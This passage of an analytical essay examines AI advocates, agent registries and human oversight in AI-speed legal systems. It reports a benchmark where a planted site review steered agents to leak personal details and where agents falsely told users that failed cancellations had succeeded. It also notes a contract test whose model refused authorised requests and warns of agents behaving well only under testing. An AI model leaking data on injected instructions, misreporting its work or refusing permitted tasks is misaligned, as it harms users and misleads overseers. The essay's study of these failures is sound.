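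People have long had this problem with human agents, and they usually deal with it by paying for results, watching the agent and suing if the agent cheats. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that these methods will work well on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and act at superhuman speed and scale. Riedl and Desai add that a program can't be fined or imprisoned for misbehaving, as a human agent can.

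The objection is serious, but an advocate can still be worth having. Without one, the pensioner depends on the company's bookkeeping agent and perhaps an AI adjudicator, neither of which she chose. An advocate would let her rely instead on a single system that she chose and can dismiss. Most people can't check their doctor's work either, so they rely on licensing, lawsuits and other doctors. Her position depends on whether similar safeguards will exist for AI advocates and on how well such agents serve people now.

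### Claude bargains with Claude

In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic tested agents that bargained for people over real belongings. Sixty-nine of its employees each received 100 dollars to spend. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted offers and haggled in the office chat system, and no human could step in until the agents had finished.

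Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and the employees didn't know which. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

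People did better with the stronger model, Opus, than with Haiku. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the average price was only $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

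The employees with Haiku mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred those of Haiku, the weaker agent, even though they could compare the results of all four markets side by side, which no ordinary customer can do. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

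Telling the agent to drive a hard bargain made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but mainly because they had asked for more to begin with. So a person with a weaker advocate may not be able to compensate by telling it to try harder.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market friendlier than most, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. Anthropic was also studying its own products.

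### Agents under pressure

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested agents against websites that try to trick them. The benchmark has 1,920 simulated booking tasks, such as reserving a flight or ordering a laptop, and 288 tasks that involve cancelling a subscription. In each booking task, the agent knows the user's requirements, her budget, 12 personal details, and which of those details it must ask about before sharing. To succeed, it must make the right booking, share only what the service needs, ask the user when she wanted to be asked, stay within its authority and report truthfully.

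Seventeen models that anyone can download had success rates ranging from 2% to 82%. A simple program that Liu wrote for the tasks succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible. The most common breach, which occurred in 22% of ordinary bookings, was that the agent submitted a detail that the user had told it to ask about first. The service usually needed the detail, so these breaches may have done less harm than one would expect from that rate, but the agent still ignored a plain instruction.

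The site's tricks made things worse:

| What the site did | How often the agent gave away personal details | How often it did so without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Added two "recommended" fields to the form | 58% sent a detail the service didn't need | 2.4% |
| Showed a review telling AI assistants to include two personal details | 41% sent at least one of the two | 0.7% |

When the site made cancelling difficult, 440 attempts failed, and in 184 of them the agent told the user it had succeeded. A user who believed this would keep paying for a subscription she thought she had cancelled. More than half of the false reports (108) came from the smallest model. Nine of the 17 models completed every difficult cancellation.

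In Liu's tests, the models that asked the user more unnecessary questions tended to do worse, partly because the smallest models repeated themselves. Instructions sometimes made a large difference. When the user had said in advance that she didn't want any special offers, no agent accepted one or agreed to pause the subscription instead of cancelling. Without that instruction, agents did one or the other in 168 of 1,343 attempts. But giving the agent a checklist of its duties, or filtering out the site's tricks, raised success on booking tasks by at most nine percentage points in the two models Liu tried.

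The tests all used simulated websites, and Liu switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it. The tests also left out the commercial models that most people use, which may well do better. Even so, an 82% success rate at booking flights and tables is a poor basis for letting an agent conduct a lawsuit unsupervised.

### Three ways to keep an advocate honest

Krier expects competition to deal with disloyal agents, because customers will soon spot bad agents and leave them if switching is very easy. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to get harder, since an agent that has spent years learning a person's habits serves her better than a new one could. A rule letting customers take their data with them would help. But a customer who doesn't know she is losing money has no reason to switch, and Anthropic's employees generally didn't know they were. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an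 economics paper on AI agents, also predicts that users will accept somewhat worse decisions to save effort.

The American company DoNotPay shows how long customers can go without reliable information about an advocate. It sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which gave legal advice and wrote legal documents. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceiving customers, alleging that it had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer or paid any lawyers to check the quality. The final order (FTC, 2025) required DoNotPay to pay 193,000 dollars and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

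DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The case doesn't establish that DoNotPay's documents were bad, since part of the complaint was that nobody had checked their quality. Some people had subscribed more than three years before the order. Competition can work only if somebody publishes trustworthy comparisons early enough for customers to use them.

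Liability, the second possible safeguard, doesn't require every customer to be alert. A company that has to pay when its agent cheats a customer has a reason to prevent the cheating. But the law has to give the customer a claim against the company, and somebody has to discover the cheating. As with the tax office's wrongful seizures, if the company had to compensate only the few who complained, it would keep most of what it gained.

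The third safeguard is to judge an advocate by results that a person can see. This works well for some tasks. The users whose agent falsely reported a cancellation could have learned the truth from their next card statement. Checking results doesn't help the shopper who paid 450 dollars, because the 425-dollar offer doesn't appear on any statement she receives. She can judge an agent by its results only if she knows what a loyal agent would have achieved.

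She could sometimes learn that from other people's results. No seller in Project Deal could have worked out that Haiku was losing them about $2.68 an item, but Anthropic could, because it had assigned the models at random and recorded hundreds of deals. A consumer organisation could do the same by assigning advocates to volunteers at random. It could also give each advocate a practice set of accounts with known errors and count how many the advocate finds.

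### When two advocates share a flaw

The pensioner could also hire a second advocate to check the first. Suppose the company has committed 1,000 breaches and each advocate misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second will miss about 10 of the 100 that the first missed, so together they miss about 1% of the breaches.

Now suppose that half of each advocate's misses come from a flaw they share, such as assuming that a transfer to a sister company can never be a sale. Both miss the same 50 breaches for this reason. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950, or about 5.3%. If those other mistakes are independent, the second advocate misses about 5.3% of the first one's 50, which is between two and three. Both advocates therefore miss almost 53 of the 1,000 breaches, or about 5.3%.

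| Advocates | Breaches that all of them miss, if their mistakes are independent | If half of each one's misses come from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more advocates will never uncover the 50 breaches hidden by the shared flaw. She would also have trouble noticing the flaw, because it makes the advocates agree more. Each confirms about 95% of what the other finds, compared with 90% if their mistakes were independent, so she might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they had become more reliable.

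Kolt expects most legal AI to come from a few base models, so shared flaws could be common. In Project Deal, both sides of every deal used models from one developer. If the company keeps its books with the same model the pensioner's advocate uses, the overlap could be more than half. The errors left in the books would be those the model failed to detect when it made them, and a second copy is likely to miss them too. If nine-tenths of each advocate's misses came from a shared flaw, hiring a second advocate would reduce the share of missed breaches only from 10% to about 9%.

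The pensioner should therefore choose an auditor from a different developer, but even that may not be enough, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Testing both AIs on practice accounts with planted errors would show how often they miss the same ones. If each misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors and the two have only about 10 of those misses in common, their mistakes are close to independent, at least for errors of that kind.

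The auditor also needs an incentive to disagree with the first advocate. If she pays the auditor for each error that it finds and a neutral party confirms, it gains from exposing the first advocate, much as each side in a debate between AIs gains from exposing the other. If the same company sells her both the first advocate and the auditor, the company gains when they agree.

### What the law requires of an advocate

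Human agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty. If a client gives an agent $10,000 to buy goods and the agent finds them for $9,000, he can't keep the difference. Because of this duty, the client doesn't have to list in advance every way the agent might cheat her. The duty applies because the agent agreed to act for her. A program can't agree to anything, so the duty would have to fall on the company that provides it.

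Those companies mostly don't accept it. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the Stanford project, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of them expressly accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, adds that nothing requires developers to disclose their agents' conflicts of interest. It calls for companies whose agents serve consumers to have a legal duty of loyalty.

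Greenwood suggests that, without waiting for legislation, companies that build agents on top of these models could make specific promises in their own contracts, such as never letting a seller's commission influence a recommendation without disclosing it. A specific promise is easier to test than a general duty. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini such a contract and tested it on 47 invented scenarios. An AI judge passed its answers in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The model's failures were often refusals of requests that the user had authorised.

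The results provide very little evidence about loyalty, because only two of the consumer scenarios and one of the business ones tested for conflicts of interest. The model passed all three, but it may have behaved well because the contract it was given required it to. A real agent might also have instructions from its maker that the user never sees. To enforce such a contract, the pensioner would again have to start by noticing a violation, this time by her own advocate.

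Rules about who may practise law also limit what an AI can do for a person. In most of the United States, people without a licence may not represent others in court or advise them on their specific legal problems, though anyone may represent herself. An AI advocate can probably help the pensioner write a claim that she files under her own name. Whether it could advise her to accept the company's offer is much less clear, and it couldn't argue for her at a hearing. These rules protect clients from incompetent help and lawyers from cheaper competitors.

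### Can the company read what she told it?

A client can be frank with her lawyer because attorney-client privilege usually prevents the other side from obtaining what they say to each other. American law also protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, under a separate rule called work product. In 2026 judges began to decide whether either protection covers conversations with an AI.

Bradley Heppner, who faced fraud charges over the collapse of a financial company, had already hired lawyers when he used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his defence. In February, Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them. *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* (Hancock, 2026) explains that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality because Claude isn't a lawyer and its consumer terms allowed Anthropic to collect what users typed and pass it on to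 the authorities. His claim that the documents were protected as work product also failed, because his lawyers hadn't directed him to prepare them.

Three judges in civil cases have been more protective. According to the National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026), judges in Michigan and Colorado held that a person loses work-product protection only by giving the material to an opponent or making an opponent much more likely to get it, and that typing it into ChatGPT does neither. In June a Texas judge agreed and protected most of a businessman's conversations with ChatGPT, but his company had to reveal which evidence from the case it had shared with the tool.

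These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because privilege depends on confidentiality and work-product protection mostly doesn't. If the pensioner prepares her own claim with an AI, the company probably can't read her drafts, at least in courts that follow the civil rulings.

But an advocate that monitors her affairs all year records a lot before anyone thinks of suing. Suppose she tells it in March that she may once have agreed to leave out sales through sister companies, and the dispute starts in October. Work-product protection probably wouldn't cover the March conversation, because she wasn't preparing for a lawsuit, and attorney-client privilege wouldn't cover it, because no lawyer was involved. The company could ask the court for it. A right-holder who knows this may keep things from her advocate, and it will then serve her less well.

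Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, criticise the ruling for threatening the access to legal services that AI could provide. People who can afford a lawyer may have a way around the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* quotes Rakoff as writing that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Rakoff also left open whether a private tool would be treated differently. An advocate that runs on the pensioner's own computer, as Kapoor and his co-authors propose, would share nothing with its maker, so she would have a better argument that she expected confidentiality, although the advocate still wouldn't be a lawyer.

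### Who gets a good advocate

Krier isn't very worried about unequal access in the long run, because he expects agents to become extremely cheap. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a better bargaining agent, unlike a better phone, often harms the person on the other side. In Project Deal, for example, each dollar that an Opus seller added to the price came from a buyer.

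He does think governments or charities should provide a basic agent for people who can't afford one, as governments provide public defenders. Or they could give people vouchers to spend on an agent they choose, much as Sweden gives families vouchers for schools. He would be generous with vouchers for legal representation and dealings with government, but would not pay for arguments about parking. Kapoor and his co-authors would have the state support the models and computing power behind the agents. They also suggest that a user could tell her agent to deal only with agents as capable as itself. That might work for buying a bike, but the pensioner already has a contract with the company and can't choose which agent it uses.

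How much a basic agent helps depends on the task. If the records are open, an agent that can add up the sales correctly will find the same 400 dollars as the best one available. When she has to bargain over a settlement or argue about what "revenue" means, it matters how her agent compares with the company's. Public money would therefore help most with monitoring and simple claims. In negotiation, the company could respond to a better public agent by buying a better one of its own.

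Vouchers have two advantages over a single public agent. If the government gave the same agent to ten million people, a flaw in it would make them all miss the same breaches, and they could not discover this by comparing results. People with vouchers would choose different agents, and some of those agents would catch breaches that others missed. Vouchers would also help when the government is the opponent. Someone disputing a Robodebt demand would have had good reason to refuse an advocate supplied by the department demanding the money.

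## Rules and institutions designed so that people can follow them

An AI advocate helps the pensioner keep up with a legal system that moves too fast for her. The other main remedy is to change the system so that she can follow it, or at least turn to an accountant or judge who can. Most proposals deal with only one obstacle.

| Proposal | Obstacle it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delays before a trade, payment or penalty becomes final | Speed | Money sits idle, and honest people wait too |
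| Contracts that pair ordinary text with code | Opacity | Somebody has to draft the important terms twice |
| Limits on the length of rules and how often they change | Volume | Contracts lose some useful detail |
| Registers of AI agents | Opacity about who is responsible | Whoever runs the register gains power over everyone's agents |
| Human courts, random reviews and juries | Opacity, if the people involved look closely | Judges' and jurors' time |
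| AIs that obey the law themselves | None, though there would be fewer breaches to find | Owners give up some control over their agents |

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Stock exchanges have experimented with delays for years. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During this delay, which traders call a speed bump, the exchange updates the prices of certain orders so that fast traders can't trade against them at outdated prices. This works only because the price updates don't go through the cable, since delaying everything equally wouldn't change what arrives first.

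Adding a day to every legal step would also not help the pensioner, because the company's software would still act before she had opened her post. A delay helps her only if she can act while the company has to wait.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, which is why traders in London raced to be a few millionths of a second early. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a more thorough change, in which an exchange would collect orders and hold an auction at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Traders would submit sealed bids, and everyone who traded in an auction would get the same price.

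Suppose an investor has offered to sell a share for 10 pounds when news comes out that makes it worth 10.10. In an ordinary market, the first trader to accept gets it for 10 pounds, however small his lead. In a batch auction, two traders who react within the same tenth of a second count as equally early. They have to outbid each other for the share, which pushes the price up towards 10.10, so the investor keeps most of the ten-pence gain.

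In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim wrote that continuous markets wrongly treat computers as infinitely fast, and that trading in batches might make sudden small crashes less likely. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, claims that batches would also make markets simpler for regulators and investors.

Lawmakers could borrow the idea that arriving slightly earlier should not count, though people need far longer than a tenth of a second to read a contract. Bankruptcy law already applies this idea by giving creditors of the same rank the same share of what they are owed. Suppose a company has 600,000 dollars left and owes a million dollars to ordinary creditors. If it paid claims in full in the order they arrived, fast AI agents could take everything within a second. Under bankruptcy law, the pensioner would get 240 of her 400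 dollars even if she filed weeks after the others, as long as she met the deadline. The rule helps when many people have claims on the same pot of money, but the pensioner still has to know that she has a claim.

### What a three-day delay costs

A law could give people time to object by requiring a three-day hold on hard-to-reverse automated payments and penalties. The hold would cost the recipient roughly the amount held times the yearly return they could have earned on it, times 3/365. For $10,000 at a 5% return, that is about $4. At a 100% return, which might be realistic if AI made the economy grow much faster, it is about $82.

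The benefit of the hold doesn't grow as its cost does. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong, and the hold always gives the victim enough time to stop it. The hold then saves an average of 20 dollars on a payment of 10,000. That easily justifies a cost of 4 dollars but not 82, and the cost equals the saving at a return of about 24% a year. Above that, a company could correctly argue that the hold costs more than it saves. A government might still keep it, because each recipient loses a little while the victim of a wrong payment could lose 10,000 dollars. But the pressure to abolish it would grow with the economy.

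There are ways to make a hold cheaper:

- **A shorter hold.** One hour at a 100% return costs about 1.14 dollars. An AI advocate could check a payment in that time, but a person at work or asleep couldn't.
- **Investing the money.** Whoever holds it could keep it in a fund and give the return to the side that wins. The recipient then loses only the use of the money for three days.
- **A guarantee.** A recipient could take the money at once if an insurer promised to repay it after a successful objection.

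A delay protects people only if they use it. A three-day hold on a payment does not help someone who first learns of the payment from her monthly statement, so the three days should start when she receives notice. She also needs accounts that she or her advocate can check within those three days.

### Contracts with two versions

If a program carries out the contract, the pensioner needs to know what the program will do. Lawyers can write the important terms in both ordinary language and code, and Blycha and colleagues compare two methods for this. In the unified method, the code restates the text. This is difficult with a word like "reasonable", because somebody would first have to turn it into exact rules.

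They prefer a paired method, in which the code need not mean the same as the text beside it. In their example, the text requires an AI agent buying cinema tickets to act "as a good agent", while the code requires it to ask for instructions five times in every 24 hours and to buy nothing if nobody answers. The code determines what happens at the time, but the text prevails in a later dispute unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The parties can also appoint a person or an AI to check each act against the text before it goes ahead.

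The paired method keeps flexible words in contracts, but a person can't rely on the readable version to know what will happen. Suppose the pensioner's text entitles her to 1% of all sales, and the code leaves out sales through sister companies. She has understood her contract correctly and would win in court, but she gets too little every month and has to notice the shortfall and sue.

The company could make the difference visible by attaching worked examples, such as 20 sample sales with the payment the code would calculate for each. If one example showed a payment of zero for a sale through a sister company, she or her advocate would have a good chance of spotting it.

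A government could limit how long consumer contracts are and how often companies change them, because two clear versions of a contract don't help a person who has too many contracts to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read a contract of 1,000 words. If she has 50 contracts of that length and each company changes its terms once a year, rereading them all takes her 3 hours and 20 minutes a year. If the companies change their terms every week, it takes her about 173 hours a year.

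Companies could get around a word limit on contracts by moving the detail into other documents. A one-page contract might say that "revenue" has the meaning given in the company's accounting policy, which runs to 400 pages. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover every document the contract relies on. Shorter terms also tend to be vaguer, so people might need a tribunal to decide what the terms mean.

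### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A pedestrian can use a car's number plate to find out who is responsible for the car that hit her. Registers of AI agents would do something similar. Blycha and colleagues propose the most detailed version in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which dates from November 2026. If a company used an agent to make payments, the system would work roughly like this:

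1. **Registration.** The company enters the agent in an independent registry. The entry links the agent to an identified legal person, here the company, and a digital fingerprint links the entry to the actual software.
2. **Legal instruments.** The company attaches contracts and policies that set out what the agent may do, such as making payments of up to 1,000 dollars. They contain text for people and clauses that a computer can apply.
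3. **The check before each act.** The agent tries to pay someone 5,000 dollars. Before the money moves, a program called a legal interlock compares the payment with the instruments. It can allow the payment, deny it, forward the question to a system with more information, or escalate it to a responsible person. Here it denies the payment.
4. **Comparison.** If the other side also uses a registered agent, that agent's interlock makes its own check. Both sign a record of the rules they applied and the result, and software compares the two records.
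5. **Revocation.** If the agent breaks its instruments or the company withdraws its authority, its credential becomes invalid, along with those of any agents it has created. Other registered agents then refuse to deal with it.

Nobody has to watch thousands of payments a second, because the responsible person makes most of the decisions in advance by approving the clauses.

The design could also help AI advocates. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, partly because a bank can't verify what the customer authorised. If the pensioner's advocate could prove that it was acting for her and had permission only to read her statements, a bank would have less reason to block it.

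But the registry would have a lot of power. If banks accepted only registered agents, an official could lock the pensioner's advocate out of her accounts by removing it from the register. Blycha and colleagues oppose letting AI companies run the legal infrastructure that governs them, because of the conflict of interest. A government registry also needs safeguards against abuse, such as a right to appeal before a removal takes effect.

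The pensioner already knows which company owes her money, so registration would tell her little. If she were looking for the owner of an unknown agent, she might need help from the registry or a court, because the public record leaves out names. The check before each act could be more useful to her, but if the bookkeeping agent never records a sale, there may be no act to check.

The paper lists several limits. Poor drafting could do more harm than the system prevents. For example, without a clause against it, an agent could mislead customers about prices while keeping to its spending limit and list of approved partners. The comparison in step 4 usually finds a mismatch only after the agent has acted. A contract between two companies may not cover an outsider whom their agents harm. Someone with the means and motive can also run an unregistered agent, which registered agents can refuse to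 deal with but can't stop. Reid and colleagues point out that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, so it is hard to see who could make all of them register.

There is also no evidence yet that the architecture reduces harm. According to the paper, simulations on a supercomputer are comparing it with existing controls, and the results will be published separately. The claim that it would make some failures impossible still needs a formal specification and an analysis of how someone might attack the architecture. Good simulation results would justify a trial with real companies, but they would hardly justify a law requiring everyone to register.

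Blycha and colleagues also can't guarantee that the responsible person will think carefully about the cases that reach her. The system records who approved each act, which may make some people more careful.

### Why human reviewers miss mistakes

Lawmakers often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to review its work. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that such review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded from the research that people generally can't do what these policies expect. People defer to algorithms too readily, and when they overrule one, they often do it badly. The policies can also do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe and letting agencies and the companies that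 sell it avoid responsibility.

Newer experiments mostly support him. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed 55% of the advice. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so improving the AI did more good than relying on human reviewers.

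People are also less likely to correct a mistake when it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with help from an AI corrected fewer of its errors when each correction meant extra work. An official who can agree with the computer in one click, but has to write a page of reasons to disagree, has the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

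A clearer display of an AI agent's work may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an agent had done. One new design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. In court, making people more confident but no more accurate would do more harm than good.

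People with legal training can miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a case in which a lawyer's filing cited decisions that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which stood until an appeal court overturned it.

Other evidence weakens the case that reviewers are bound to fail. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker in the few studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks, though the participants in Gaudeul's experiment were professionals too.

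Human review seems to work best on narrow questions that the reviewer can check against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment and points them to the relevant evidence. With the software, reviewers were about five percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address, for instance.

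Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a narrower proposal, that the law should require tests of whether oversight works. It accepts that oversight can work, and mentions child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. Under such a rule, a body whose arbitrators sign AI-drafted awards would have to show how many planted errors the arbitrators catch.

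Such tests would still assess the official. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person affected can understand and challenge the decision. A reviewer who approves a correct ruling against the pensioner without comment has done his job, but the pensioner may be no better able to tell that the ruling was correct.

### Human courts, lotteries and juries

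A country could let AI adjudicators decide most cases and keep a human court of last resort. If the adjudicators decided ten million cases a year, 1% were appealed, and each judge could decide 200 appeals a year, the country would need 500 judges, or 2,500 if 5% were appealed. The judges' interpretations of the law could also bind the AI adjudicators, so a single ruling on what "revenue" means might decide thousands of similar cases.

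This court would hear only the cases that people brought to it. After 20 years of reading AI-written rulings, its judges might no longer be able to try a case from the beginning.

Choosing cases at random for full human review would help with both problems. Unlike in an audit, people would decide the case themselves without seeing the AI's answer, and their decision would count. Reviewing one case in 1,000 would mean 10,000 cases a year and, at ten hours per case, would require about 60 full-time judges.

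Random review could also discourage cheating, but only with severe penalties. Suppose a company gains 400 dollars each time it submits false records, and human judges examine one case in 1,000 and always spot the fraud. Cheating pays unless the penalty is more than 400,000 dollars. If the judges examined one case in 100, the threshold would fall to 40,000 dollars. The court should select cases for review after both sides have submitted their evidence, so that a company can't save its honest records for the human judges.

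Juries would put more pressure on companies to be clear, because someone has to explain the case to twelve strangers. If the company can't make its accounts clear to the jurors in three days, the pensioner probably had no chance of understanding them. Those three days would take up 36 working days of the jurors' time, so a 400-dollar claim would rarely justify a jury unless it raised a question that affected many people.

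In 1980 an American appeals court held, in a dispute over Japanese television sets, that parties can lose the right to a jury if a case is too complicated for jurors to decide rationally. In an AI-speed legal system, a company could make almost any dispute that complicated. A better rule might be that whoever wrote the contract or kept the records loses any point that the jury can't follow. Judges already tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, and the new rule would extend that principle to records.

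Sheer length could also sway jurors, as it seems to have swayed people in the Hackenburg study, so each side should have the same word limit.

### AIs that obey the law themselves

Developers could also try to build agents that refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should obey a broad set of laws even when their owners tell them not to. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owners but will break the law for them. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which it could do without giving them rights.

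Kolt discusses the wider field of legal alignment, which he, Nicholas Caputo and others set out in January 2026. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to follow "legal rules, principles, and methods", so that they comply with particular laws and also respect the values that keep legal institutions legitimate.

This would help the pensioner more than most of the other proposals, because she would have no breach to notice if the agent refused to commit one. But an agent that is trying to obey the law can still make bookkeeping mistakes, like those that cost her 400 dollars a year. It might also interpret "revenue" in its owner's favour and sincerely report that it had complied. And she could not easily tell a law-following agent from a henchman that behaved well during tests.

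Telling an AI agent to obey the law restrains it only if somebody else controls what the law says, and Kolt expects agents to help shape the law, including the rules that govern them. Suppose AI systems draft 1,000 small amendments a year and legislators approve them in bundles. One lets a company pay people in credit for its own products. Another cuts the time to object to an account from a month to a day. The company's agent obeys every amendment, and the pensioner's income shrinks without anyone breaking the law.

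The Autonomy Under Law Architecture could speed this up. Its instruments can apply the legislation in force at the moment of each act, so an amendment could affect the pensioner before anyone had read it.

Developers could avoid the circularity by training agents to follow the law as it stood on a fixed date, but that law would soon be out of date. A more practical answer is a constitution that lets only human legislators change the rules on AI agents' duties, the protection of property and the time limits for objecting. Legislators would have to debate each change separately and wait several months before it took effect. This would also slow useful reforms, so the list of reserved rules should be short.

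Kolt thinks humans and AI agents may reshape the law together, a process he calls legal coevolution, and he hopes this will preserve human agency. People would need to understand legal drafts well enough to reject the bad ones.

### Could a slower country keep its rules?

A country with slow, readable law would have to compete with countries without it. Companies already choose between legal systems. Many large American companies, for example, are incorporated in Delaware but do little of their business there. If a three-day hold on payments cost a company $82 on every $10,000, the company would have a reason to send its payments through a country without a hold.

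Experience at two stock exchanges suggests that a slower system can survive for years without others copying it. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, as most large exchanges already had. IEX has kept its speed bump but handles only a small share of American trading. Investors choose an exchange for many reasons, so neither case proves that slower systems can't last.

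Faster growth would make it harder for a country with slow law to compete. Suppose slow law reduces a country's growth rate by one-twentieth. If its rival grows by 3% a year, the country grows by 2.85%, and a rival that started out the same size is 3% larger after 20 years. If the rival grows by 30% a year, the country grows by 28.5%, and the rival ends up 26% larger. Few voters would notice a 3% gap, but with a 26% gap the country might lose a good deal of influence.

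Slow law has commercial advantages. Many foreign companies choose English law and the London courts for their contracts, although neither is cheap or quick, partly because they expect predictable rulings. Companies whose accounts people can check may also be able to borrow at lower rates than those whose accounts no human can check. That advantage would fade if AIs supplied most of the money, because they could check the accounts themselves.

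The most promising way for a country to stop companies from avoiding its rules by locating elsewhere is to apply those rules based on where the person they protect lives. EU law already does this to some extent. If a foreign company targets consumers in an EU country, they can usually sue it in their own country's courts, and a contract can't take away the main protections of their own law. The company can still avoid these rules by giving up those customers, so the method works as long as they are worth keeping.

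The country's courts could also refuse to enforce a foreign ruling that the losing person had no real chance to understand or contest. Under the main treaty on international arbitration, courts can already refuse to enforce an award if a party could not present its case. Refusing would protect a person's house or local bank account, but if her income came from a company abroad, it would not make that company pay.

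Countries could also agree on a minimum standard, so that none would gain by abolishing the delay. More than 130 countries addressed a similar problem in 2021 by agreeing to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. The United States has since obtained an exemption from much of it for its own companies. An agreement to keep the delay would face the same pressure, since the largest economies would have the most to gain by leaving.

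Pressure to drop a rule can also come from inside government. The European Commission proposed deleting the EU's off-switch rule for certain smart contracts about two months after it took effect. A government that wants to keep a compulsory delay should publish how many wrongful payments the delay stops each year, because companies will publish what it costs them.
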